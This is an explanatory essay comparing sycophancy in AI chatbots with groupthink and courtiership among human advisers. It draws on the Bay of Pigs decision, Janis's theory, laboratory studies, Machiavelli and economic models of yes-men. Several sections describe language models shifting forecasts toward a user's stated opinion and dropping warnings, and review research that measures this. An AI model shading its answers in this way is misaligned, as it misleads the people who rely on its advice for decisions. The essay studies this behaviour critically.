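# Sycophantic AI advisers compared with groupthink and flattery among human advisers

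## Two ways human advice fails and how machine advice resembles them

Sycophancy is shifting advice toward what the recipient believes or wants, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The word traditionally described people who surround the powerful. In the early 2020s, AI researchers also began to use it for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because the models' answers can lean toward the user's opinion. Leaders now take advice from both people and AI. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders, cited by TechTarget, 60% of executives regularly used AI to support their decisions.

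Suppose a chief executive wants to buy a competitor. She tells her advisers that the purchase will pay for itself in three years and asks what they think.

The finance director belongs to a close-knit team that has worked toward the deal for months. He doubts the three-year figure, but everyone else in the room seems sure, so he decides the point is minor and says he supports the plan. The head of strategy expects the deal to lose money. He owes his post to the chief executive and wants to keep it, so he leaves the worst estimate out of his slides and also says he supports the plan. The chief executive then gives the proposal to a chatbot and says she is convinced by it. If she had asked a neutral question, the chatbot would have estimated six years and included a warning. Because she has stated her opinion, it replies that three years is ambitious but achievable and gives some arguments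 in favour.

She has now heard the same thing three times, for three different reasons.

### Groupthink, courtiers and language models

The finance director's silence is an instance of groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's name for a group's drive toward agreement that overrides its appraisal of the alternatives. Janis developed the idea in the early 1970s by studying American foreign policy disasters, including the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. In *Groupthink*, he distinguished it from silence out of fear, in which an adviser deliberately suppresses a doubt. Members of a group affected by groupthink suppress their doubts without meaning to, because they have absorbed the group's norms and dislike disunity, which inclines them to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes.

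Janis's own evidence is less clear-cut than that. He lists self-censorship as a symptom of groupthink and gives the example of Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on President Kennedy's staff, who wrote a memorandum strongly objecting to the invasion but kept quiet in the meetings. In practice, groupthink covers both people who have stopped doubting and people who still doubt but say little, and neither group may be seeking a reward.

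The head of strategy is a courtier, an adviser whose position depends on the leader's favour and who shapes advice to keep it. This is close to what dictionaries mean by a sycophant. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) collected definitions from five online dictionaries, and the recurring elements are flattery, insincerity, deference to the powerful and personal gain.

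Officials in modern governments can also behave like courtiers. Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes this in a piece for the FDA, a union for senior public servants. After a change of government, she writes, some officials raise too few objections because they want to prove that they can work with their new ministers. She calls this "candoism". Officials have some reason to worry about their standing. Sir Douglas Wass, the most senior official at the Treasury when Margaret Thatcher came to power, lost influence after giving inconvenient advice on her Chancellor's first budget.

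A language model has no job to lose and no colleagues to fall out with. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next word from its training data (Fortune, 2026). After this training, developers adjust the model further, partly using people's ratings of its answers, in a stage called preference training. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) describes the worry that a model can learn to win approval this way without learning to be truthful or helpful.

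*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) treats intent as a fundamental difference, describing human sycophancy as deliberate manoeuvring for personal or professional ends and machine sycophancy as a product of training data, optimisation objectives and design choices. This distinguishes the chatbot from the courtier, but it distinguishes the chatbot less clearly from groupthink, which Janis also thought was largely unintended. The chatbot has no scheme, like the finance director, but it directs its agreement at the one person whose approval counts, like the head of strategy.

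*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 70 papers on the subject, treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs and assumes nothing about intent, since researchers usually cannot observe it. This approach also suits people, whose motives are not much easier to observe. Requiring a motive would prejudge the comparison between human and AI advisers. Sycophancy here means a pattern in the advice, and groupthink and the courtier's dependence are two explanations for that pattern.

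Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, set three conditions, all of which must hold before they apply the label to a model's answer:

- The user gives a cue to a belief, a preference or a self-image.
- The answer shifts toward that cue.
- The shift damages the answer's grounding in evidence, for example by leaving a premise unexamined or a caveat out.

Warmth alone does not meet the third condition, so an adviser who delivers bad news kindly is not a sycophant. A sycophantic answer can also be free of false sentences, and every line on the head of strategy's slides could be accurate. Ye and colleagues include selective evidence, hedging and the omission of alternatives among the forms of sycophancy.

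### Serving a leader's goals and bending the facts

Part of an adviser's job is to help the leader carry out her decisions. If a chief executive has decided that the company should grow by acquisition, a good adviser looks for companies to buy and works out how to pay for them, even if the adviser would have preferred to build a new factory. Advice starts to fail when the leader's opinion changes what the adviser tells her about things that do not depend on it. These include facts, such as what the competitor she wants to buy earned last year; forecasts, such as how long the purchase would take to pay for itself; and judgements of merit, such as whether the purchase is better than the alternatives.

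*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gives an example of a distorted forecast. A boss is convinced that a deal will close. An employee who has met the clients is nearly certain that it will not, and tells the boss that things might not work out but there is still hope. The employee has not endorsed the boss's view but has shifted the forecast toward it, and the boss will plan accordingly. Such softening is not loyalty, because it works against the leader's own goals. An article on ArcaMax makes the same point with the example of a general who asks about an infantry division's combat-readiness, where a pleasing answer could lead to a dangerous decision.

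The British government has written the distinction into its rules for officials. The 2015 version of *The Civil Service code* requires civil servants to base their advice on the evidence and not to ignore inconvenient facts. Once ministers have decided on a policy, civil servants must not obstruct it by declining to act. An official who warns in March that a scheme will run over budget, and then works hard to deliver it in June, has followed both rules. Special advisers, the political appointees who serve individual ministers, are exempt from the code's requirements of objectivity and impartiality, but they must still be honest and not deceive or knowingly mislead ministers.

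OpenAI drew a similar line for its models. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants them to behave, OpenAI (2025) asked for evidence-based answers to factual questions. It also wanted the models to argue a side on request, such as the case for limiting city buildings to three storeys. A model that makes this case for a mayor who asks for it is being useful. But if the mayor asks whether the limit would raise rents, and the model softens its answer because the mayor sounded keen, it has failed at its job. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains an October 2026 reorganisation of the document, which made faithfulness to human intent one of five underlying values. The mayor's intent is to have a liveable city, and being faithful to it may require contradicting the mayor's belief about rents.

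Instructions often carry assumptions. "Draft the board paper for the purchase" assumes that the purchase makes sense. Botas and colleagues tested models on instructions as well as questions, and counted compliance as deference only where the model clearly ought to question the assumption, for instance because the user's goals depend on an accurate answer. That seems a reasonable rule for human staff too. A speechwriter can leave the three-year figure alone if the chief executive knows it is optimistic, but if she is about to borrow money in reliance on it, somebody has to tell her that it is optimistic.

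### Why agreement alone proves nothing

An adviser who confirms that a purchase will pay for itself in three years is doing the job properly if the claim is true. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses arithmetic to illustrate the difference between sycophantic and genuine agreement. A model that agrees with a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5 is being sycophantic, but it would be genuinely agreeing if the user had claimed 6.

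Leaders rarely ask questions whose answers are already known. Nobody knows at the time how a merger will turn out, and an adviser who says yes out of fear may prove to be right. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, therefore judge a model's change of answer by the support available at the time rather than by the result, since credible evidence can point to the wrong answer and an unsupported claim can be true.

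Even a visible move toward the leader's opinion may be legitimate, because the leader may know something the advisers don't. *BASIL* (2025) argues that a user's stated belief can count as evidence. Botas and colleagues give the example of a patient who changes her mind on hearing a doctor's diagnosis, which nobody would call flattery. If the chief executive has spent a week touring the competitor's plants, her confidence should carry some weight with her advisers. Her confidence becomes a problem when it moves the advice without adding any information, or moves it further than the information justifies.

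One way to check whether advice depends on the asker's stated view is a reversed-view test, which repeats the question with the same facts but the opposite view. Researchers often test language models with matched prompts of this kind, as *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes. The test is much harder to run on a finance director, who remembers the view the chief executive expressed before.

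Botas and colleagues turn the idea into a measurement of degree. For a single claim they write many prompts that convey different levels of belief in it, and screen out any that bring in new evidence. They then estimate two probabilities for each exchange: *v*, how likely the user seems to think the claim is, and *c*, how likely the answer makes it sound. The relation they fit is

logit(*c*) = α + β · logit(*v*),

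where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The constant α captures how plausible the answers make the claim sound when the user seems undecided. The slope β captures how far the answer follows the user, and the score is the average slope across claims, multiplied by 100. A β of zero means that the user's attitude makes no difference. With a β of 0.2, an adviser who would give a deal even odds in front of an undecided boss would put it at about 61% in front of one who sounds 90% sure. A shift of that size could easily pass for tact.

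### The points of comparison

One of the six questions in comparing people with machines is where the pressure to agree comes from. The finance director feels it from colleagues, and the head of strategy feels it from the person who controls his job. For the chatbot, the nearest equivalent is a training process that ended before the chief executive typed anything. The source matters because it limits who can reduce the pressure. The chief executive can promise her staff that she will not punish bad news, but making the same promise to a chatbot removes no threat, because the chatbot never faced one.

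Schlesinger sat silent, but he had put his objections on paper, and doubts like his can resurface in a second meeting or a resignation letter. It is less obvious whether any comparable dissent lies behind a model's agreement.

The advice may also leave the leader surer of the plan or less willing to hear the next objection. Much then depends on whether she can notice that the advice is being adjusted to suit her views. Du and colleagues observe that human flattery often has an audience, such as others in a meeting, who may ridicule it. A chatbot's user is usually alone with it. Du and colleagues also argue that a skilled human flatterer can endorse a position before the leader has fully stated it, whereas a model mostly reacts to what the user has already written.

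A bad decision can harm employees or citizens who never saw the advice behind it. Human and machine advisers also differ in what a person must give to obtain their agreement. A courtier wants a career in return, while a chatbot is available at any hour for a subscription fee.

A remedy that works for human advisers may not work for AI advisers, or the reverse. Human institutions have had a long time to develop remedies. *The Civil Service code*, for instance, requires departments to protect officials from penalties when they report pressure to break the code. With an AI adviser, developers can retrain the model and users can rephrase their questions. A rule that protects officials who fear for their jobs would not correct a model, because it has no such fear.

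## How a group of advisers suppresses doubt

Janis wanted to explain how able people come to suppress their doubts, as the finance director did. President Kennedy had asked after the Bay of Pigs how he and his advisers could have been so stupid, and Janis took up the question. He ruled out stupidity because the men who approved the invasion were among the most gifted ever to serve an American government.

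### Janis's model

Janis built the theory from six decisions. Four ended badly: the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs, and the escalation in Vietnam from 1964 to 1967. The other two, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the response to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, went well. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews the research on the theory and traces how the model grew. Janis's 1972 book named four conditions that precede groupthink, and his 1982 revision, which added the Watergate cover-up as a case, named seven.

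The model is a causal chain:

1. Certain conditions make a group vulnerable. Its members are close-knit, which Janis thought the most important condition. They have little contact with outside experts, their leader promotes a preferred option, and they have no methodical procedure for deciding. The revision added that the members think alike, that an outside threat puts them under stress, and that they have low self-esteem, perhaps after a recent failure.
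2. The members start to seek agreement for its own sake.
3. Eight symptoms appear.
4. The group decides badly. It considers too few options and objectives, neglects the risks of its favourite, never returns to options it has rejected, searches poorly for information, takes in mainly what suits it, and makes no plan for failure.

A poor outcome then becomes more likely, though a group can decide badly and be lucky.

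Four of Janis's eight symptoms of groupthink concern how members see themselves and others. Members think that they cannot fail and that their cause is moral, they explain away warnings, and they stereotype their opponents as weak or stupid. The other four concern what members say to each other. They censor their own doubts, take silence for consent and so believe they are unanimous, and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some appoint themselves "mindguards", Janis's word for people who keep unwelcome information away from the group.

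### The Bay of Pigs decision

Kennedy inherited the plan from President Eisenhower, who in 1960 had approved a covert programme against Fidel Castro's government at a proposed cost of $4.4 million. By the time of the invasion the budget had reached $45 million, according to the National Security Archive (2026), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified records. The programme had begun with broadcasting, political organising and paramilitary training, and had become a seaborne landing by Cuban exiles.

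Doubts came up in Kennedy's first days in office. At a Pentagon meeting on 28 January 1961, his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, in effect questioned whether such a small force could achieve anything worthwhile, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. Kennedy asked twice in early February whether his departments had settled their differences over Cuba, and he wanted to hear about any that remained, according to a chronology reproduced by the A-Mark Foundation.

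The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, evaluated the plan at about the same time. Their seventeen conclusions appear in the State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*. The exiles had a ground force of 826 and had done no amphibious training, while Castro had 32,000 soldiers and police and a militia of at least 200,000. The chiefs called the supply plans "marginal at best" and admitted they knew the force's fighting quality only from second- and third-hand reports. Without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, they expected the Cuban Army to eliminate the beachhead eventually. In their last conclusion, they nevertheless gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success".

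The chiefs gave no number, so "fair" could mean one chance in three or two in three. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, they made their assessment conditional on significant local support within the first two days. Other officials sounded much more confident in papers from the same weeks. On 8 February the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told Kennedy in a memo excerpted by the A-Mark Foundation that the Defense Department and the CIA were now "quite enthusiastic". Eleven days later Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge of the operation, wrote in a paper from the same collection that the force had "a good chance of overthrowing" Castro. Bissell was giving his own estimate and may not have had the chiefs' wording in mind. But a president who read "fair" from the generals and "good" from the CIA could easily have concluded that they agreed.

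Kennedy could also have concluded that failure would be survivable. Bundy reported that the two departments expected the invaders, at worst, to escape into the mountains, and Kennedy focused on this fallback when he discussed the plan that day. But the brigade never trained to fight as guerrillas.

The chiefs' evaluation was also of a landing at a different beach, near the town of Trinidad. In March the planners moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs and named the new version Zapata. The chiefs had compared alternative sites, but when investigators asked after the invasion whether the chiefs had ever acted on the Zapata plan, the reply was that a general had told them of the change. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, one participant in that session said there had been "no plan—only concepts".

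Janis saw stereotyping in the group's assumption that Castro's air force and army were too weak to stop a small brigade. The handling of the papers also fits his condition about procedure. American Heritage describes a series of unstructured meetings that ended with Kennedy sitting silently while Bissell collected the papers.

Several people did object. Schlesinger warned in February, in *Memorandum From the Presidentʼs Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy*, that the world would blame the United States however well it disguised the operation, and that the new administration would lose the goodwill it had gained. But he hedged the warning by allowing that the "drastic decision" might have to be made and by suggesting ways to limit the damage, such as luring Castro into attacking first.

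Bowles (1961) was blunter in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Bowles)*, telling his superior, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, on 31 March that he found the proposal "profoundly disturbing". According to Janis, Rusk acted as a mindguard by not passing the objections of Bowles and other outsiders on to the group.

In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Lemnitzer)*, Lemnitzer (1961) approved an extra destroyer on 1 April to escort the invasion convoy. Three days later Kennedy met his advisers at the State Department. He had also invited Senator William Fulbright, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. A general's notes of the meeting appear in the same official volume as Lemnitzer's memorandum. Fulbright spoke against the plan, and Rusk also opposed it. McNamara, who had questioned the plan in January, now approved of the general concept.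 Kennedy said he would rather slip the exiles in by groups of 200 to 250, but a colonel working for the CIA told him that Castro would eliminate such groups one by one.

After Fulbright's speech, Kennedy went on to other business without asking anyone to respond. Janis treated the lack of discussion as important evidence that the group took its own morality for granted. He also thought the group had an illusion of unanimity, but the notes give less support for that. Two people of high standing had opposed the plan in front of everybody, and a colonel had contradicted the President. However, the general wrote up the notes on 9 May, when nobody had any reason to play down an objection.

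Schlesinger did not raise his own objections in the discussion. The next day he sent Kennedy a memorandum, also in the volume with Lemnitzer's, apologising for not having given a "properly ordered answer" when Kennedy asked his opinion after the meeting. He wrote that he opposed the landing, but only because he thought the risks of going ahead slightly outweighed the risks of abandoning it. In his memoirs he explained that speaking up would have achieved little except to earn him a reputation as a nuisance. Janis counted this silence as self-censorship. He also classed Robert Kennedy, the President's brother, as a mindguard for telling Schlesinger that the President had made up his mind and that it was time to help him.

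The objectors then stopped objecting. On 6 April, two days after opposing the plan, Rusk told Kennedy that it was as good as could be devised. On 10 April Schlesinger sent a long paper on how to manage opinion after the landing, which advised that "when lies must be told, they should be told by subordinate officials." The British code for civil servants asks officials who have given a warning to help carry out the decision, but Kennedy had not finally decided. At the meeting on 6 April he asked for the last date on which he could cancel, and the answer was 16 April.

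About 1,500 exiles landed on 17 April, by American Heritage's count. They ran short of ammunition from the first day and surrendered on 19 April, according to the inquiry's *Memorandum No. 2 From the Cuba Study Group to President Kennedy* (1961). *The "Confessions" of Allen Dulles*, an article about the CIA's director at the time, reports that almost the entire brigade was killed or captured.

The uprising the CIA expected never came. The agency's Inspector General, Lyman Kirkpatrick, investigated for almost six months and found "no intelligence evidence" that Cubans in significant numbers could or would join the invaders, according to the National Security Archive. He also concluded that CIA officials had misled the White House about the prospects and should have told the President to halt the operation. The officer who ran the paramilitary side instead blamed political restrictions, above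 all the cancellation of air strikes on the day of the landing.

### Kramer's political explanation

In 1998 Roderick Kramer, a Stanford scholar of organisations, re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using material that Janis had lacked, including declassified documents, oral histories and participants' memoirs. He concluded that the desire to keep the group together mattered less than Janis had argued. He thought Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences, and wanted to avoid damage to their reputations and losses they considered unacceptable.

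Much in the 1961 papers fits Kramer's view that Kennedy heard the objections to the Bay of Pigs landing but gave more weight to other concerns. Kennedy asked for disagreements in February and had heard several by April. Bissell warned in February that if Kennedy cancelled, the exiles would come home angry and talk to the press. Schlesinger's memorandum opposing the landing conceded that cancelling might suggest a failure of nerve and would raise Castro's prestige. Kennedy's questions at the April meetings were largely about whether the United States could plausibly deny its part.

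Political calculation is a weaker explanation for the forecast that Cubans would rise up. A president anxious about his reputation has good reason to check such a forecast, because a public failure would hurt him more than cancelling the invasion. The political case for going ahead depended on the forecast, yet Kennedy's advisers never properly tested it, and the CIA officials who knew how thin the evidence was did not tell him. Their behaviour is hard to describe as groupthink because they were defending their own project. But the group around Kennedy still failed to press them, and this is the part of Janis's account that holds up best.

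Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, interpreted Kramer as wanting to amend the theory by adding that the wish to keep political power may itself produce groupthink in governments. Kramer's own conclusion departed further from Janis, moving the explanation from the psychology of small groups to the psychology of politics. Another reassessment, *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998), kept the focus on the group and attributed both disasters to a "runaway norm", an expectation within the group that escalates.

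### Tests on historical cases

Janis chose his cases himself and knew how each had ended. Other researchers tried to code cases more systematically, and Esser describes their methods and results. In 1979 Philip Tetlock analysed public statements by the main decision-makers in Janis's cases. As the theory predicts, leaders in the groupthink cases talked about the issues in simpler terms and praised their own side more than leaders in his other cases. The theory also predicts that they would disparage their opponents more, but they did not.

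Tetlock and four colleagues published a larger study in 1992, covering ten cases. They used a Q-sort, in which a rater arranges a set of statements by how well each describes the case. The raters sorted the statements from the point of view of a particular historian who had written about the case, and the researchers compared the results with the pattern expected from an ideal case of groupthink. The results supported all seven of Janis's classifications. The appeasement of Nazi Germany by Neville Chamberlain's cabinet also matched the groupthink pattern, but the American missions to rescue the crew of the ship Mayaguez and the hostages in Iran did not, although Janis had suspected groupthink in both.

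The team then used a statistical model to estimate the strength of each link in Janis's chain. Faults in structure and procedure, such as a leader who promotes an option, led strongly to agreement-seeking. Agreement-seeking led to the symptoms, which led to poor decision-making. The links from cohesion and from a stressful situation were weak. A weakness of the study is that historians write knowing the outcome. An author who knows that an invasion failed will look harder for silenced doubters, and the raters had only what the author found.

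Clark McCauley's 1989 reanalysis looked at eight decisions, counting the missile crisis as two. All eight groups were cohesive, but he classed only six of the decisions as groupthink, so cohesion did not predict which ones were. The best predictors were insulation, a leader who promotes an option, and similarity among the members. He also found that the advisers in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam cases had gone along in public without being persuaded in private. Schlesinger is an obvious example. In the other four groupthink cases, the advisers had come to believe in the decision.

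Groupthink is hard to distinguish from courtiership in other cases too. Bertram Raven argued in 1974 that Nixon's men during Watergate were not especially fond of each other but were united by loyalty to Nixon and the desire to belong to his circle. Janis disagreed, saying the core group of five had been close. Paul 't Hart reached a conclusion like Raven's in his 1990 study of the Iran–Contra affair, a scandal in the Reagan administration. He described "anticipatory compliance", in which officials did what they thought Reagan wanted.

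The main evidence that a poor decision process leads to a poor result is a 1987 study of 19 international crises by Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth. The more defects they found in a process, the worse the outcome tended to be for American interests. This supports the idea that careful deliberation leads to better outcomes, but it does not show that agreement-seeking caused the defects, which could also come from haste or bad intelligence. *Decision-Making during Crisis*, Beckner's thesis on three decisions of the Kennedy administration, found that the cases with more groupthink also tended to have poorer processes, but three cases cannot settle much.

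The jurors in the drug trafficking trial of John DeLorean, a car manufacturer, met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink, but Christopher Neck and Gregory Moorhead found none of its symptoms. The jurors had no leader pushing a verdict, and they worked methodically.

### Experiments on cohesion and leadership

Esser found eleven laboratory studies of groupthink from the theory's first 25 years. In these studies, researchers gave small groups a problem to work on and changed one or two of Janis's conditions, but no study tested the whole model.

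Experiments gave little support to Janis's idea that cohesion leads groups to suppress doubt. Researchers created cohesion by forming groups of friends rather than strangers, by telling members falsely that their personalities matched, or by offering a reward to the best group. Two of the studies found no effect. In Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment, members of the less cohesive groups censored themselves more, the reverse of what Janis expected. A 1994 meta-analysis of nine studies found no overall relation between cohesion and decision quality, though there was a hint of harm in larger groups whose members were close because they liked each other.

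Janis's defenders can fairly reply that an hour in a laboratory creates little of the attachment that forms in a cabinet. Marlene Turner and colleagues argued in 1992 that most experiments also left out the members' sense of being a group, which they considered essential. They had members of some groups wear group labels and discuss what they had in common. The researchers also threatened some groups with being filmed and, if they did poorly, having the film shown in training classes. Groups with both the shared identity and the threat made poor decisions, but so did groups with neither, which the original theory does not predict. In a further experiment, threatened groups did better when they had a distraction that could excuse a poor performance. Turner argues that members were protecting a good image of their group, and that the excuse made this less urgent.

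Results were more consistent for directive leadership, in which the leader reveals a preferred option before the advisers have debated. In a 1977 experiment by Flowers, subjects played school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order. Each member received some facts the others did not have, so an observer could count how many came up in discussion. Groups with directive leaders used less of the available information and proposed fewer solutions. In 1982 Fodor and Smith found much the same in groups whose leaders had scored high on the need for power.

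In Leana's study, groups ranked six employees in the order a company should lay them off. When a directive leader stated a preference early, the group tended to accept it, but its members expressed less private agreement with the leader's solution than members of other groups did. They had accepted the solution without being convinced, and McCauley thought the same had happened in the Bay of Pigs decision.

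In Richardson's 1994 study, groups under directive leaders mentioned fewer facts, decided faster and reported more self-censorship and mindguarding. But Richardson's questionnaire measured individual symptoms poorly. Among 284 respondents, answers to the five questions about each symptom were only weakly related, with reliability between 0.02 and 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The total score had an acceptable reliability of 0.70, and the counts of facts did not depend on the questionnaire. Using a different questionnaire in 1986, Moorhead and Montanari found that leaders who promoted a solution discouraged dissent, but that their groups considered more alternatives.

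It is harder to say whether the narrower discussion produces worse decisions. Turner and Pratkanis cite the experiments by Flowers, by Fodor and Smith and by Leana as showing no harm to performance. Flowers never measured the quality of the decisions, as Esser points out, so her study is not evidence either way. In several experiments, the subjects chose from a fixed list or ranked its items, so the best option was unlikely to go unmentioned. The evidence supports the modest claim that a leader who speaks first hears fewer facts and options, and may win agreement from people who do not privately agree. How much this harms decisions presumably depends on what the missing facts were.

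### Rejecting or repairing the theory

In *Beyond Fiasco*, Aldag and Fuller (1993) wanted to replace groupthink with a more general model of how groups solve problems. They held that a study supports the theory of groupthink only if it finds all the conditions, symptoms and defects, and hardly any study passes that test. Esser and a colleague preferred to treat groupthink like a medical syndrome, which a doctor can recognise without finding every sign. They had coded 88 statements from the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and those that fitted the theory outnumbered those that contradicted it by two to one.

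Turner and Pratkanis describe three readings of Janis. On a strict reading, groupthink occurs only when all the conditions are present. On an additive reading, it gets worse as more of them are present. They found no published evidence for either. On the third reading, the result depends on which conditions are present in a given situation. This reading fits the evidence best, but it is also the hardest to disprove, and it is little help to a leader who wants to know in advance whether her advisers are at risk.

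Researchers have proposed different revisions to the theory. Tetlock's team would drop cohesion and stress from the model and keep the structural and procedural faults. Turner and Pratkanis keep cohesion, but define it as the effort to maintain a good shared image. In 2005 the social psychologist Robert Baron argued that groupthink occurs in a far wider range of groups than Janis imagined. If he is right, the experiments failed to support Janis's special conditions because groupthink does not require them. In 1998 Esser thought it was too early to accept or reject the theory, and valued it mainly for the ideas it had prompted.

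Almost nobody in the dispute over groupthink denies that a leader can narrow a discussion by declaring a preference. The disagreement is over whether a close-knit group narrows it further, and whether all the parts of groupthink belong in one theory.

### A single machine adviser

A chatbot advising the chief executive has no colleagues, so it cannot mistake other advisers' silence for agreement or keep their memos from her. Several models that read each other's answers might influence one another, but she has consulted only one. Her chatbot is therefore not part of a close-knit group, the condition Janis thought most important for groupthink. But cohesion predicted groupthink poorly in the historical cases and in the laboratory, so its absence is not much of a safeguard.

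Directive leadership needs only a leader and someone who answers her. When the chief executive types that she is convinced by the purchase and then asks for comments, she is doing what the directive leaders did in the experiments. The chatbot leaves out a warning it would have included if the question had been neutral, much as Flowers's groups left out facts. The slope that Botas and colleagues fit can test for this, because it measures how far a model's answer follows the user's apparent belief. The experiments show that stating a preference first is risky, but they had human subjects, and people who give way to a leader may be thinking about their standing or about the time, so the results cannot show that a model responds for the same reasons.

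A chief executive who asks again is also less likely to get an independent answer from the chatbot than from her staff. Leana's subjects still disagreed in private, so a leader who suspects that she has silenced her staff can take them aside one at a time and repeat the question. If she repeats it to the chatbot in the same conversation, the chatbot is still responding to text that includes her opinion.

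## Why individual advisers tell leaders what they want to hear

A courtier can mislead a leader without help from a group. Niccolò Machiavelli discussed this problem in *The Prince*, a book of advice for rulers. He wrote it soon after 1512, when the Medici family regained power in Florence and dismissed him from a senior post. He offered the book to Lorenzo de' Medici as a gift, hoping to win favour and become an adviser again.

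### Machiavelli on flatterers

In chapter 23 of *The Prince*, Machiavelli writes that people take so much pleasure in their own affairs that they deceive themselves, which leaves rulers open to flattery. The only protection he sees is for people to understand that the truth will not offend the ruler, so a ruler who punishes candour will hear flattery. But if everybody may tell him the truth, they stop revering him. Patapan's *Machiavellian Advisors* suggests that this happens because open discussion puts the ruler on the same level as the people he consults, and because regularly deferring to advice shows everyone who really governs.

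Machiavelli's solution is for the ruler to choose a few wise men and let only them speak freely, and only on matters he raises. He should ask them about everything, listen patiently, and get angry if he learns that anyone is holding back. Then he should decide alone and stick to his decision.

Chapter 22 is about keeping ministers faithful. A minister who thinks more of himself than of the ruler will never be a good one, so the ruler should give him enough honour and wealth that he wants no more and fears any change. This may well stop a minister from plotting. It also gives him, like a courtier, a great deal to lose by annoying the ruler.

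Earlier writers had recommended educating rulers in virtue, so that praise would not sway them, or relying on true friends, who would be candid. Patapan notes that Machiavelli uses neither remedy. Machiavelli assumes that all advisers look after themselves unless necessity prevents it.

Patapan argues that Machiavelli's solution never fully works, and that Machiavelli knew this. A ruler needs judgement to pick wise advisers, but the vanity that makes him enjoy flattery will also affect whom he thinks wise. His advisers will each pursue their own interests and contradict each other, and a ruler with poor judgement cannot reconcile their advice. If he relies on one very able man instead, Machiavelli expects that man to soon take the state from him. A ruler's temperament can also be a problem. The Emperor Maximilian told nobody his plans while he was making them, but he was agreeable, and people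 talked him out of them once he began to carry them out.

Machiavelli concludes that "a prince who is not wise by himself cannot be counselled well". Patapan considers this a reversal, since the previous chapter recommended judging a ruler's intelligence by the men around him. He thinks Machiavelli planted the contradiction to show how easily a vain reader overlooks unwelcome advice. That reading may be too ingenious, because the two chapters agree if good advisers are a sign of a ruler's judgement but not the source of it. Patapan's practical point does not depend on the contradiction. A ruler can use rewards to tie his advisers' interests to his own, but he still needs judgement to know whether their advice is good.

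### Judging advisers by whether they agree

Machiavelli blamed flattery largely on the vanity of rulers. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast showed that even a boss who has no vanity and wants the truth can turn her staff into yes-men. He studied firms that rely on subjective evaluation, where a supervisor's opinion of the work replaces an objective measure.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a blog post about the paper, describes the basic model. A boss wants to know some number. An employee can investigate it, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate will be. The boss cannot see how hard he works, and nobody will learn the true number in time to check his answer. She has only a rougher estimate of her own, so she rewards him for coming close to it.

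In a hypothetical case, a chief executive asks an analyst how many years a purchase will take to pay for itself. His study points to six years. The error in his estimate has a variance of 1, compared with 4 for hers, so his is much more reliable. She reduces his bonus in proportion to the square of the gap between his figure and hers.

If the analyst knows nothing about her estimate, his best guess at it is six, because they are both estimating the same thing. He reports six, and the scheme works as she intended. It also rewards care, because the squared gap averages 1 + 4 = 5 after a careful study, while a sloppy study with a variance of 4 would raise the average to 8.

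Then he overhears a remark suggesting that her estimate is about three, with an error variance of 5. From his study alone, he would predict an estimate of six, also with an error variance of 5. The two clues are equally precise, so his best prediction of her estimate is halfway between them, and he protects his bonus by reporting 4.5.

The most accurate answer he could give is not exactly six either, because her view is some evidence about the deal. Weighting his study and the remark by their reliability gives 5.7 years. The move from 6 to 5.7 is legitimate learning, and the move from 5.7 to 4.5 is sycophancy. Both gaps widen if she simply tells him her figure:

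| What the analyst knows about her estimate | Most accurate report | Report that pays best |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 years | 6 years |
| A vague remark suggesting 3 | 5.7 years | 4.5 years |
| The exact figure, 3 | 5.4 years | 3 years |

In the last case he can earn the full bonus without doing a study, so the chief executive loses both the honest report and the work behind it.

Prendergast concluded that a firm faces a trade-off between making employees work and keeping them honest. It may do better to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for truthful reports. He also expected the desire to conform to make decision-making more centralised, presumably because a boss gains less from delegating to people who repeat her own opinion.

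Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied with a proof that a well-designed contract can avoid the trade-off and secure both effort and truth. In the example, the chief executive could ask the analyst for two numbers, his own finding and his guess at her view. She would combine them into a prediction of her estimate and base the bonus on how close the prediction came. He would then have no reason to misreport either number, and a careful study would still raise his expected bonus as long as his guess was uncertain. However, she would need to know how reliable each number was, and few managers would know that.

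Competition among employees can worsen this problem. Cummins and Nyman (2013) modelled employees who gather private information for an investment decision and compete for a prize. In the model, the contest can push them toward decisions that agree too much with preconceived notions, and paying each employee under an individual contract reduces this effect.

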